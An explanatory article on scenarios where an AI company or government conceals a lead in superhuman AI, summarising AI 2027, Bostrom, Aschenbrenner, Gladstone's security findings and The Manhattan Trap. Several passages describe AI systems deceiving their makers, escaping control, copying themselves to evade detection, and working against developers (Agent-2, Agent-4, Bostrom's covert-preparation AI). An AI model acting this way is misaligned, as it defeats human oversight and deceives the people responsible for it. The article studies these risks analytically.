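# Scenarios of a covert lead in superhuman AI held by a lab or state

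## What a covert AI lead is and what decides whether it matters

A covert lead in artificial intelligence (AI) exists when a company or state has systems well ahead of everyone else's and conceals the size or existence of that advantage from those who would respond by racing to catch up, or by regulating, stealing or sabotaging the systems. The term excludes a company that is ahead but publishes everything it measures, and a government whose classified AI programme produces mediocre systems.

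AI developers finish a model some time before they release it and use it themselves in the meantime, so outsiders usually know only about somewhat older models. Reports from late 2026 describe a large gap between internal and released models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers. This gap leads forecasters to ask what would happen if the unreleased models became superhuman and whoever held them kept quiet about it.

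A lab or state can withhold an AI model without concealing it. When OpenAI built the text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it announced the model and published its results but held back the full version for about nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Anyone interested knew that GPT-2 existed and roughly what it could do, and could respond. A concealed model is one whose existence or abilities the holder hides. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional example called Agent-2, whose full abilities are known only to a small circle inside an invented company, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies. A developer that announces a model, withholds it, and then keeps improving it without telling anyone has moved from withholding to concealing.

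### The terms

A modern AI model is a very large artificial neural network. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, first to make the network predict text well and then to make it follow instructions and complete tasks. The resulting weights fit in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

A holder needs chips both to train the system and to run it. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which people count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *AI 2027* puts the training of OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 operations and that of its successor, GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25, nearly seventy times as many. Running a model takes a little compute for each answer but a lot for thousands of copies working at once.

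Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it. The most important use here is research on the next system. Forecasters measure the effect with a research multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work produces as much progress as a week and a half without AI.

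The internal frontier is the most capable set of AI systems that exist anywhere, released or not. The public frontier is the most capable set that outsiders can use or test. The gap between them doesn't measure the size of a covert lead, because it can be large even when no one has such a lead. For example, four companies may each have an equally strong unreleased model, so that none is ahead of the others, or a company that is ahead may have announced the gap, so that its lead is no longer secret.

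Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Some writers define these terms differently. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 post from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, defines AGI as matching the best human at every cognitive task. A prediction of secret AGI under that definition is about a considerably stronger system than a prediction under the usual one.

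### Where the idea came from

A hidden lead in jet engines would be valuable, but a hidden lead in AI might also help build the next AI. This argument goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's team at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the subject, finds the argument in Good's work as early as 1959.

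An early version appears in Good's essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted child, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. He thought there ought eventually to be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join up. This scenario involves no concealment, since each side knows that the other has a machine.

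Good gave the idea its lasting form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (argument reproduced at organism.earth). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. He argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

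Good's argument about what machines could do leaves open whether one builder would pull ahead of the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. Much depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, sets out Bostrom's three classes of transition: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (days or less). He thought a slow transition was the least likely. Without extensive collaboration beforehand, he expected one project to go through the transition alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage on the way.

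The book also contains a phase named "covert preparation", which is easily mistaken for a covert lead. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarises a scenario in which researchers build an AI that learns to improve itself, and the AI then forms a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it needs to. There the AI deceives people, including its makers, whereas a covert lead involves people hiding what they have from other people. Bostrom discussed covert leads separately. He noted that an ordinary software business could serve as a front for a secret project, and he did not rule out that intelligence agencies would miss such a project entirely. But he was writing when AI research seemed to need little more than a personal computer, and training at the frontier now fills data centres.

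The economist Robin Hanson objected to the central premise in a 2014 review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that a project can overtake the world only by innovating faster than everyone else combined, and that better software would speed up outsiders' innovation too. A project could isolate itself to stop others from building on its gains, but it would then give up the revenue that would let it grow. That lost revenue is a drawback of secrecy even if his first argument is wrong. Hanson was writing about a small project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, though, and his objection is weaker against a company that owns a large share of the world's AI chips. He also expected that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too long.

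The usual historical comparison for a covert AI lead is Ultra, the intelligence that Britain and its allies got by reading enemy ciphers at Bletchley Park. Ultra would have lost much of its value if Germany had learned of it and changed its ciphers, and acting on the intelligence could give the secret away. The holder of a hidden AI lead would also risk losing its advantage by using it.

### Hidden from whom?

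A description of an AI lead as secret is incomplete unless it specifies who doesn't know about it. Britain shared its success against the German Enigma cipher with the United States but concealed it from the Soviet Union, then also an ally. The audiences that matter for an AI lead are the public, the legislature, rival companies, allied governments and hostile intelligence services. They have different means of reacting, and the holder can deceive some of them while others know.

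AI Futures Project expects the leaders of an AGI project to fear the public, which can protest, boycott and vote, and the legislature, which can cut off money or pass a law. It expects them to keep quiet partly to avoid a backlash or a shutdown. The precedent it gives is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would defund it.

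Rival companies that learn what is possible can move staff and chips onto it. A company that hides a system from them gives up the revenue from selling it. Allied governments can ask for a share, demand a say in how the holder uses the system, or start their own programmes, and they will resent having learned late.

Hostile intelligence services are probably the hardest audience to fool, because their job is to uncover secrets. AI Futures Project notes that during the Manhattan Project, Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. It expects the same pattern with AGI, in which the Chinese leadership knows and the American public does not. One wartime case is weak evidence for a forecast, but it shows that a holder can hide a lead from its overseers while its main adversary knows about it.

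The list of five leaves out the president and the president's staff because the same post predicts that a company would tell them early, even if its leaders had bad intentions. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it and had agreed that China must not get the technology would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. If this is right, a company would soon share its covert lead with part of its government.

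### Three durations

Three lengths of time decide whether a covert lead changes anything. Count each in months from the moment the holder gets ahead.

- The lead time, L, is how long the lead lasts before rivals match it.
- The secrecy time, S, is how long it stays hidden from an audience that could do something about it.
- The use time, U, is how long the holder needs to gain something lasting from it, meaning something that rivals cannot undo simply by catching up.

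A hypothetical company with a six-month lead and a plan that takes three months will finish with three months to spare if nobody interferes. It needs secrecy only until month 3. If the secret comes out at month 2, the outcome depends on how fast others can act. A government that can take over the company's data centres within two weeks would stop the plan, but a legislature that needs half a year to pass a bill would not. In general, the holder of a lead succeeds if the time its plan takes (U) is shorter than both the lead (L) and the time until the secret comes out plus the time an effective reaction takes (S + R).

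Suppose a second company has the same 6-month lead but a plan that needs 18 months. At month 6 its rivals have equally good systems and the plan still has a year to run. Even perfect secrecy would not let it finish in time, because U is larger than L whatever the value of S. The second company therefore gains little by hiding unless it can also make its lead last longer, whereas the first has a strong reason to hide.

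Internal deployment is the obvious way to try to lengthen the lead. Suppose the second company's AI lets it make two months of ordinary progress in each calendar month while its rivals make one. After six months, the rivals reach the point where the company started, and the company is twelve months ahead of them. If the speed advantage lasts, the 18-month plan becomes feasible, but the company has to stay hidden, or at least unhindered, for a year and a half. Bostrom and Hanson disagree mostly about whether a single project could keep up such an advantage.

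A lead measured in months is also hard to interpret without knowing how fast the field is moving. The gap in what the two sides can do can widen even while the lead in months stays the same. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage) offers a simple model in which projects discover ideas, may hoard them, and progress at a rate proportional to the number of ideas they can use. Suppose one project has 100 ideas and another has 10, both hoard everything, and each doubles its stock every year. A year later they have 200 and 20. The gap has grown from 90 ideas to 180, but the laggard still needs about 3.3 years to reach the leader's current stock, the same as before.

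AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* uses the Industrial Revolution to estimate how long L would have to be for the advantage to become decisive. It claims that a great power thirty years ahead of the rest in that era could have taken over the world, so if AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (under four months) should be enough. The premises are hard to establish. No power ever had a thirty-year lead, and the scaling assumes that factories, armies and supply chains speed up along with research. Where they do not, U stays long while L shrinks, and the holder ends up in the position of the second company.

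U also varies with the route the holder takes. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, calls U the breakout time and asks whether a rogue employee could gain a decisive advantage by controlling a superintelligence for a few hours, or a military coup by controlling one for a few days. Physical requirements make a large difference to U. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer.

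The one rough figure for S comes from AI Futures Project, which guessed in 2025 that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. It expected AGI to stay secret for some months by default, with leaders trying to extend that period, but said concealment would be difficult if training AGI required learning from millions of customer interactions. On this estimate, the default period of secrecy would comfortably cover a 3-month plan but fall well short of an 18-month one.

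## Scenarios in which a company hides its progress

The most detailed story about a company hiding its lead is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through several generations of AI. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who left in mid-2024 and founded AI Futures Project to write it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present the story as a best guess, but even at publication they thought 2027 was only the most likely single year for AGI, and their median forecasts were somewhat later.

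### Nine months in *AI 2027*

Until the end of 2026 OpenBrain behaves much like a real AI company. It builds Agent-1 late in 2025, uses it for research, and releases it in early 2026 after several competitors' public models have caught up with its previous one. In January 2027 it has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and it decides not to release it. It has a good reason, because its safety team has found that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. But OpenBrain also wants to concentrate on internal research, and an outsider who heard only about the danger could not tell whether the company was being cautious or hiding its progress. Rival companies, Congress and the public do not know what Agent-2 can do. Only a small circle of insiders and officials knows, along with the Chinese spies who have been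 inside OpenBrain for years.

In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. It wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is almost the only actor that could still stop it. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is nearly as good at it as the best humans, and thousands of copies can work at once. The President decides not to nationalise the company for now and asks for better security, but the new measures come too late to stop China from stealing the model's weights. OpenBrain notices the theft and tells the White House, so both governments now know about Agent-2 and each knows that the other does. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which achieve little.

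Agent-3 follows in March. It writes code better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies. Because the company plans to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future, its safety team worries less about outsiders misusing the model and more about whether the model has the right goals. By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version in a briefing, but most academics, journalists, politicians and government employees have not, and they still underestimate the pace of progress.

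OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, before deploying them. But OpenBrain counted only external release as deployment. It used Agent-2 and Agent-3 only inside the company, so the agreement did not require it to share them, and the British government was not kept informed.

The company's defence contract also reduces the number of people who might talk. Everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect politics, and staff who sympathise with AI safety, the last group because it fears they would blow the whistle. AI does so much of the work by now that losing them does the company little harm. One spy remains on staff and continues to pass algorithmic secrets to Beijing.

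In July OpenBrain's American rivals release systems that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini to the public, while Agent-3 itself remains unreleased. Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper, and still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. In August the US government shares useful information with its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, and gives them limited access to some copies of Agent-3. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and what the allies have seen is already out of date.

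Agent-4 is also working against its makers. OpenBrain's alignment researchers, who study whether an AI has the goals its developers intended, present the evidence in an internal memo. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign allies realise that the Americans have been placating them with obsolete models, and the White House sets up a joint committee to oversee the company. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

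OpenBrain keeps its lead secret from the American public for about nine months after deciding to withhold Agent-2. No single model stays hidden for that long. The smaller version of Agent-3 is released about four months after Agent-3 itself, and the newspaper story appears about one month after Agent-4. The lead stays secret because OpenBrain has a better model ready each time the public learns about an older one.

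OpenBrain mostly fails to keep its progress secret from China. China has the weights of Agent-2 within weeks, and it learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before the Americans catch the last spy in August by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees. OpenBrain begins to have real secrets from China only after that, and two months later the whistleblower goes to the press. China still fails to catch up, mainly because it has about half as much computing power as OpenBrain, so the lead in the story depends much more on chips than on secrecy.

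The timing of the leak also depends on the assumption that evidence of a disloyal AI prompts a whistleblower to come forward. If Agent-4 had behaved well, there would have been no such memo to leak, and the nine months might have become a year or more.

### Why a company would keep quiet

Kokotajlo set out the motives for hiding progress more directly in an AI Futures Project post on training AGI in secret, released after *AI 2027*. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to fear that news of their progress would lead to a backlash or a shutdown, or make competitors race harder to catch up.

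These motives call for different amounts of secrecy. To avoid a backlash, a company has to hide its progress from the public and Congress, who have few ways of finding out. To keep competitors from racing harder, it has to hide its progress from other people who work in AI, some of whom share houses with OpenBrain's staff in *AI 2027*. Even if this works, the company may gain little. Kokotajlo now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever they hear, which is one reason he came to favor openness.

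Kokotajlo predicts that a company would bring in the White House early, partly because a President who hadn't been told might shut the project down. The White House could also help keep the secret by improving the project's security, discouraging whistleblowers and discrediting any who come forward. He thinks that probably no other part of the government could close the project without the President's approval. The President would lack the expertise to judge whether the system was safe, and would hesitate to call in many outside experts because each might leak. A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

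However, a government that learns about the system may take it over, so company leaders who expect this have a reason to delay telling the White House and to limit what they share. In *AI 2027*, someone raises nationalisation as soon as officials have seen Agent-2, and by October government representatives sit on the committee that oversees the company. Kokotajlo's argument for telling the White House is most convincing for a company that thinks a leak is likely, because it would most need the President's goodwill then.

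### Fewer people who need to know

One objection to all these scenarios is that too many people would know the secret. Kokotajlo answers that AGI would let research continue with fewer humans than earlier secret projects needed. He mentions Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, neither of which stayed secret.

An essayist worked this answer out in more detail in 2025. A dictatorship with a secret military project would like to keep its researchers on site for years, interrogate them regularly, monitor every conversation and feed them false news about the rest of the project. Such measures are expensive and get in the way of the work when the staff are human, but they are cheap with AI workers, because the company can keep the software on its own machines, read everything it writes and erase its memory. A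 very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, while the company moved junior staff to other teams so that nobody noticed a sudden exodus. The company could also use AI to watch employees' computers for signs of a leak and to keep each team ignorant of what the others were doing.

Hiding progress in these ways requires AI workers that follow instructions. Agent-4 does not, and evidence of its disloyalty reaches the newspapers. There is reason to doubt real systems too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against current AI agents. A company cannot rely on an AI to keep its secrets if the AI can get past its controls.

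Even so, an employee who raised the alarm might struggle to convince anyone. A post announcing that an intelligence explosion had begun would look like the usual hype. The data centres would be weak evidence too, since the company would have built most of them beforehand. One commenter on the essay suggested that a whistleblower would need the AI's research outputs, logs of it working on its own, or a lot of internal correspondence. The whistleblower in *AI 2027* has a document of this kind.

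### Who pays?

Secrecy also makes it harder to raise money and recruit. AI companies publicise their products partly because investors look for growth in users and revenue and a famous product attracts staff. Hiring would matter less if AI did most of the research, but someone would still have to pay for the chips. The essayist estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, a range too wide to be much use, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the working case. Private investors have funded projects on that scale. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money, the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost $54 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. Investors in a secret project would have to take much more on trust than these investors, who could see what they were buying.

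The company could instead earn its income from weaker models, which are cheaper to run and need less protection. It could also give limited access to a stronger model to a few businesses that earn a great deal from each hour of clever work, such as quantitative trading firms, or compete with those firms itself. OpenAI's sales suggest how much this might bring in. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put its annualised revenue at about $20 billion. A working range of six months to five years of sales at that rate would give about $10 billion to $100 billion, before subtracting the company's other costs. Revenue in the industry has also been growing quickly, and Lifland and colleagues note that Anthropic's has risen about tenfold a year for several years.

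Competition limits what a company can hold back to roughly the size of its lead, because customers will keep paying for a weaker model only while nobody sells a better one. OpenBrain can keep its customers with Agent-3-mini because its American rivals are about six months behind. A company a few weeks ahead would have to release nearly everything it had or lose its customers.

The essayist thinks a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning. One commenter was more sceptical, doubting that ability would jump suddenly and arguing that competition would reduce the value of having slightly smarter AI, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones and companies a step or two behind can copy the leader. If progress is gradual and predictable, outsiders should not be very surprised by what a company has built internally. And if only one or two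 firms are big enough to try, governments will know which firms to watch.

The essayist replied that progress can be smooth inside a company and look abrupt from outside. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months. At the ordinary pace, each release brings six months of progress. By June 2027 in *AI 2027*, AI has made OpenBrain's overall progress about five times faster, so a release after six months at that speed would give the public thirty months of ordinary progress at once. This is a good answer to the point about gradual progress, if one accepts the speed-up. It is a much weaker answer to the point about competition, because a rival that releases a strong model in the meantime can force the company to release early, as happens to OpenBrain in July.

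### How the scenario has held up

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario *AI 2027* with events and found that measured progress in areas such as coding ability, revenue and compute had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Some of the shortfall came from correcting their starting point, since they now thought that AI had been speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

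Their forecasts then moved earlier. They track the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to roughly 70–90% of the story's. They calculated that at 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months after OpenBrain gets a similar system in the story.

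These grades measure the speed of AI progress. They can't yet cover the concealment plot, which does not start until January 2027. AI 2027 placed OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the February 2026 post estimated that the top American companies were only zero to two months apart. A gap that small would leave a company little to hide from its competitors, unless its AI started to speed up its research much more than theirs did. A reader of the post guessed, admittedly speculating, that customers were getting the best coding models only about a month after the developers had them. The reports of a much larger gap came later in the year.

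In AI 2027, China begins merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign that this had happened. They estimated that Chinese models were about four months behind on one capability index and suspected that the true gap was larger, which would put it close to the scenario's six months. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by mid-2026, though they allowed that the weights themselves might be better protected. China steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain despite that security, so a real company would probably find it at least as hard to keep its progress secret from China.

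## Proposals for a classified national AGI project

A government could also hold the lead itself, by taking over the work and running it under the secrecy rules it uses for weapons. In most proposals, it would bring the leading companies' best researchers and their chips into a single project. Staff would need security clearances and have to accept constant monitoring. They would work in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure rooms where American officials handle classified material, and guards would protect the data centres. Each person would have access only to the information their task requires, so an engineer who maintains the chips might never learn what the newest model can do. The state would fund at least part of the project, which could use the pooled chips to run larger experiments than any one company could.

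A government can classify a project's details while acknowledging that the project exists. The US government admits that it has stealth fighters but hides much of what they can do, whereas during the Second World War it hid the very existence of the Manhattan Project. The American proposals for an AGI project mostly assume that other governments will know it exists. Such a project would give the United States a covert lead only if it concealed its progress.

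### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known case for expecting a classified national AGI project is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. He now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI (Fortune, 2025), so he has a financial interest in the forecast.

He estimates that in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models went from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student, while training compute across the field roughly tripled each year. If this trend continues, he thinks AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". AGI could then do AI research itself, and superintelligence would soon follow.

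*IV. The Project*, the essay's chapter on what governments would do, contains the rest of the argument. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He also thinks China could copy the weights and the research behind them, and he doubts that any private company could stop a determined Chinese intelligence service without help from American intelligence agencies.

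He expects officials to miss this at first, until something frightens them, perhaps an AI that hacks critical systems or the discovery that Chinese spies have been inside the labs for years. He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

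He does not think this requires literal nationalisation. The labs would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and the Pentagon would deal with them much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Civilian products would come later, as the 707 airliner followed the bombers that Boeing built for the military.

To show how suddenly a government can change course, he points to early 2020, when the United States went from near indifference about Covid to a national shutdown within weeks. The Manhattan Project began slowly too. Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research. Then for months the American committee in charge ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort started only in December 1941.

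Aschenbrenner says his main claim, that the project is coming whether or not anyone likes it, is descriptive. But the forecast is loose enough that people could disagree about whether it had come true. If the government signed large defence contracts with three AI companies and required clearances for their staff, the arrangement would closely resemble his Boeing comparison but fall well short of merging the labs and putting a few hundred researchers at a guarded site. The difference matters for a covert lead because separate contractors would still compete and lose staff to each other, while a merged project would have no domestic rival to reveal how far ahead it was.

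### What the Commission asked for

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, endorsed the idea. Its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first, as MeriTalk reported, was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to obtain AGI. The Commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, one that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is closer to the AI Futures Project's demanding definition than to the usual one.

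The Commission's recommendation is about speed and scale, although the name "Manhattan Project" suggests secrecy. The Commission asks Congress to set up and fund a programme, and the Pentagon to give it priority. The Washington Times (2024) called the wartime project secret, but that description was not part of the recommendation it quoted. Congress could follow the Commission's advice with a programme as public as the Apollo moon landings. Parts of any such programme would probably be classified because the Pentagon would be involved, but the Commission did not make its case on that basis.

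### The Gladstone investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines whether a national AGI project could be kept secure. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data centre builders and researchers at the leading labs. In November 2024 they also toured a large AI data centre with former special forces and intelligence personnel to see how an attacker would approach it.

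One of the operators described a way to destroy a key component for under $20,000. The data centre's head of security said it would then take six months to a year to get the roughly $2 billion facility running again. Defending against this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other weaknesses would take years to fix. Most American transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could be back doors for sabotage. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers and keep running even when the server is off.

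Security at the labs was no better. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable weights. He said that managers had known about the flaws for months without fixing them. Protecting the weights also would not stop algorithmic insights from leaking. Several researchers thought that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

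Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that the United States therefore has no real lead until it secures them. American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's newest work than the US government does, much as Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did.

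The evidence for this is hard to check. Most of the sources are anonymous, the published report has long redactions, and the claim that China has penetrated *every* lab relies largely on the judgement of former officials. The accounts of poor security are more convincing, because people with different jobs gave them independently and some described specific flaws. But they date from 2024 and early 2025, and some of those flaws may have been fixed since.

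Harris and Harris propose a project that would start with a new data centre, because the teams studying the problem had provisionally concluded that nobody could retrofit an existing one to the necessary standard. It would be far from any city, and the researchers would also move to new buildings in remote places. They would go through intense vetting and hand over their phones and laptops for inspection. The project could lose some of its best people as a result. A senior researcher at one lab estimated that well over half of his colleagues were born abroad, and many are Chinese nationals whose relatives Beijing could threaten.

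The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project while companies ran it from day to day, since most of the specialists consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could manage daily operations well. Investors would earn a return from any models that the project could safely sell. The state would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping the AI under control, which investors have little reason to fund. From the start, the project would also carry out offensive operations to slow its Chinese competitors.

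Harris and Harris do not expect to hide the project from China. Everyone they asked agreed that it would use too much energy to conceal, and intelligence specialists told them that splitting it among several sites would leave the links between the sites too exposed. Security measures could still protect the weights, the methods and the true state of progress. Protecting the weights matters because a thief who got them would erase the holder's lead in training and might even end up ahead, having its own discoveries as well as the stolen ones. The victim would keep only its advantage in chips, which would let it run more copies of the same model.

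### Is a takeover inevitable?

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for a government takeover is security, but a government can improve security without one. Harris and Harris themselves recommend that the National Security Agency work directly with all the leading labs, and that intelligence agencies warn the labs about threats. They think these steps are worth taking even if nobody starts a national project. If the steps worked well enough, they would remove much of the reason for starting one.

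Money is another obstacle. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI, which was close to a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. A national project would cost considerably more per year. Harris and Harris suspect that Congress would vote for that much only after AI had shown abilities as alarming as a weapon of mass destruction, and that by then it would be too late to build a secure site. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal, which relies on the government recognising the danger that late. The government might well start his project but have to run it in the existing, badly protected data centres.

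The US government can compete with China without starting a race to superintelligence, by using subsidies and controls on chip exports to try to stay ahead in technology generally. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), this was still the dominant view in American politics at the end of 2024.

### Would a race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman also attack the proposals most directly. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs that motivate a race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should not want to race.

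If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The advantage would also have to arrive very quickly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and the builders are most likely to lose control of the AI during such a rapid jump in ability. If they kept control, a few people would have more power over their own country than any democracy could check.

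The argument can be put as a small game. Suppose that each of two states scores 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. What should a state that races alone score? If the answer is 4, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and this is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of a race have in mind. If it is 2, because racing alone risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home, then each state prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this second case a trust dilemma, and its solution is inspection, not speed. (The numbers are only illustrative, and the paper's argument needs only their order.)

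A state that could race alone without anyone noticing would face no preemptive attack, so its score might rise from 2 back towards 4. Katzke and Futerman think that the scale of the work probably makes secrecy impossible. But they allow that a state could race without serious risk of war if its adversaries believed they could still win. They think this requires a contest that really is close. A state that ran its project openly and hid only the size of its lead might create the same belief. That state would have to keep spies out for as long as the deception mattered, and an adversary that found out late might panic.

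*The Manhattan Trap* is most persuasive about the danger of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites it, also warns that an AI race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war. The ban proposed in *The Manhattan Trap* is more doubtful. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could police it because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would stand apart from the ordinary economy. But the project Gladstone proposes is nearly the opposite, a partnership with commercial labs that would sell some of its models to repay investors. The national security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed dismissed cooperation with China or Russia, citing Russia's violations of an earlier missile treaty. Harris and Harris think chips that can report how they are being used could eventually make an agreement possible without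 trust, but they expect those chips to take years.

### Who would control the project?

Aschenbrenner proposes government control partly to keep company executives from controlling superintelligence. He thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, laws, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for centuries, while the special governance arrangements at AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

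Those restraints work much less well on a programme few people know about. A court can hear a case only if someone brings it, and voters cannot punish a decision they never hear of. Katzke and Futerman similarly say that racing requires a state to act quickly and in secret, and so without public input. Harris and Harris favour preparing for a project, but they also warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, and that security needs will create pressure to keep the group in charge small. They want several people to sign off on major decisions, borrowing from the nuclear chain of command, and they want overseers to talk directly to the researchers instead of relying on the leadership for information.

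The comparison with a lone executive also leaves out the possibility of several companies operating under ordinary law. Competing companies can expose each other's false claims, and an employee who objects to one company's work can leave for another. A single project would remove both checks. It might still be safer than five badly guarded labs whose work China can steal, so the choice depends a lot on how bad the labs' security would remain without it. A public project with strong congressional oversight would keep more of the restraints that Aschenbrenner values, though each additional overseer could also leak its secrets.

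### Where things stand in October 2026

Two government initiatives could be mistaken for the project that Aschenbrenner predicted. One, the Genesis Mission, is a public science programme that commits government departments to ensuring that enough energy and computing power are available. Donald Trump's administration likens it to the Manhattan Project, but The Spectator's *Why America must lead on artificial intelligence* describes it as a launch meant to remind the world that AI is more than hype. A government trying to hide a lead would be unlikely to begin with such a public launch.

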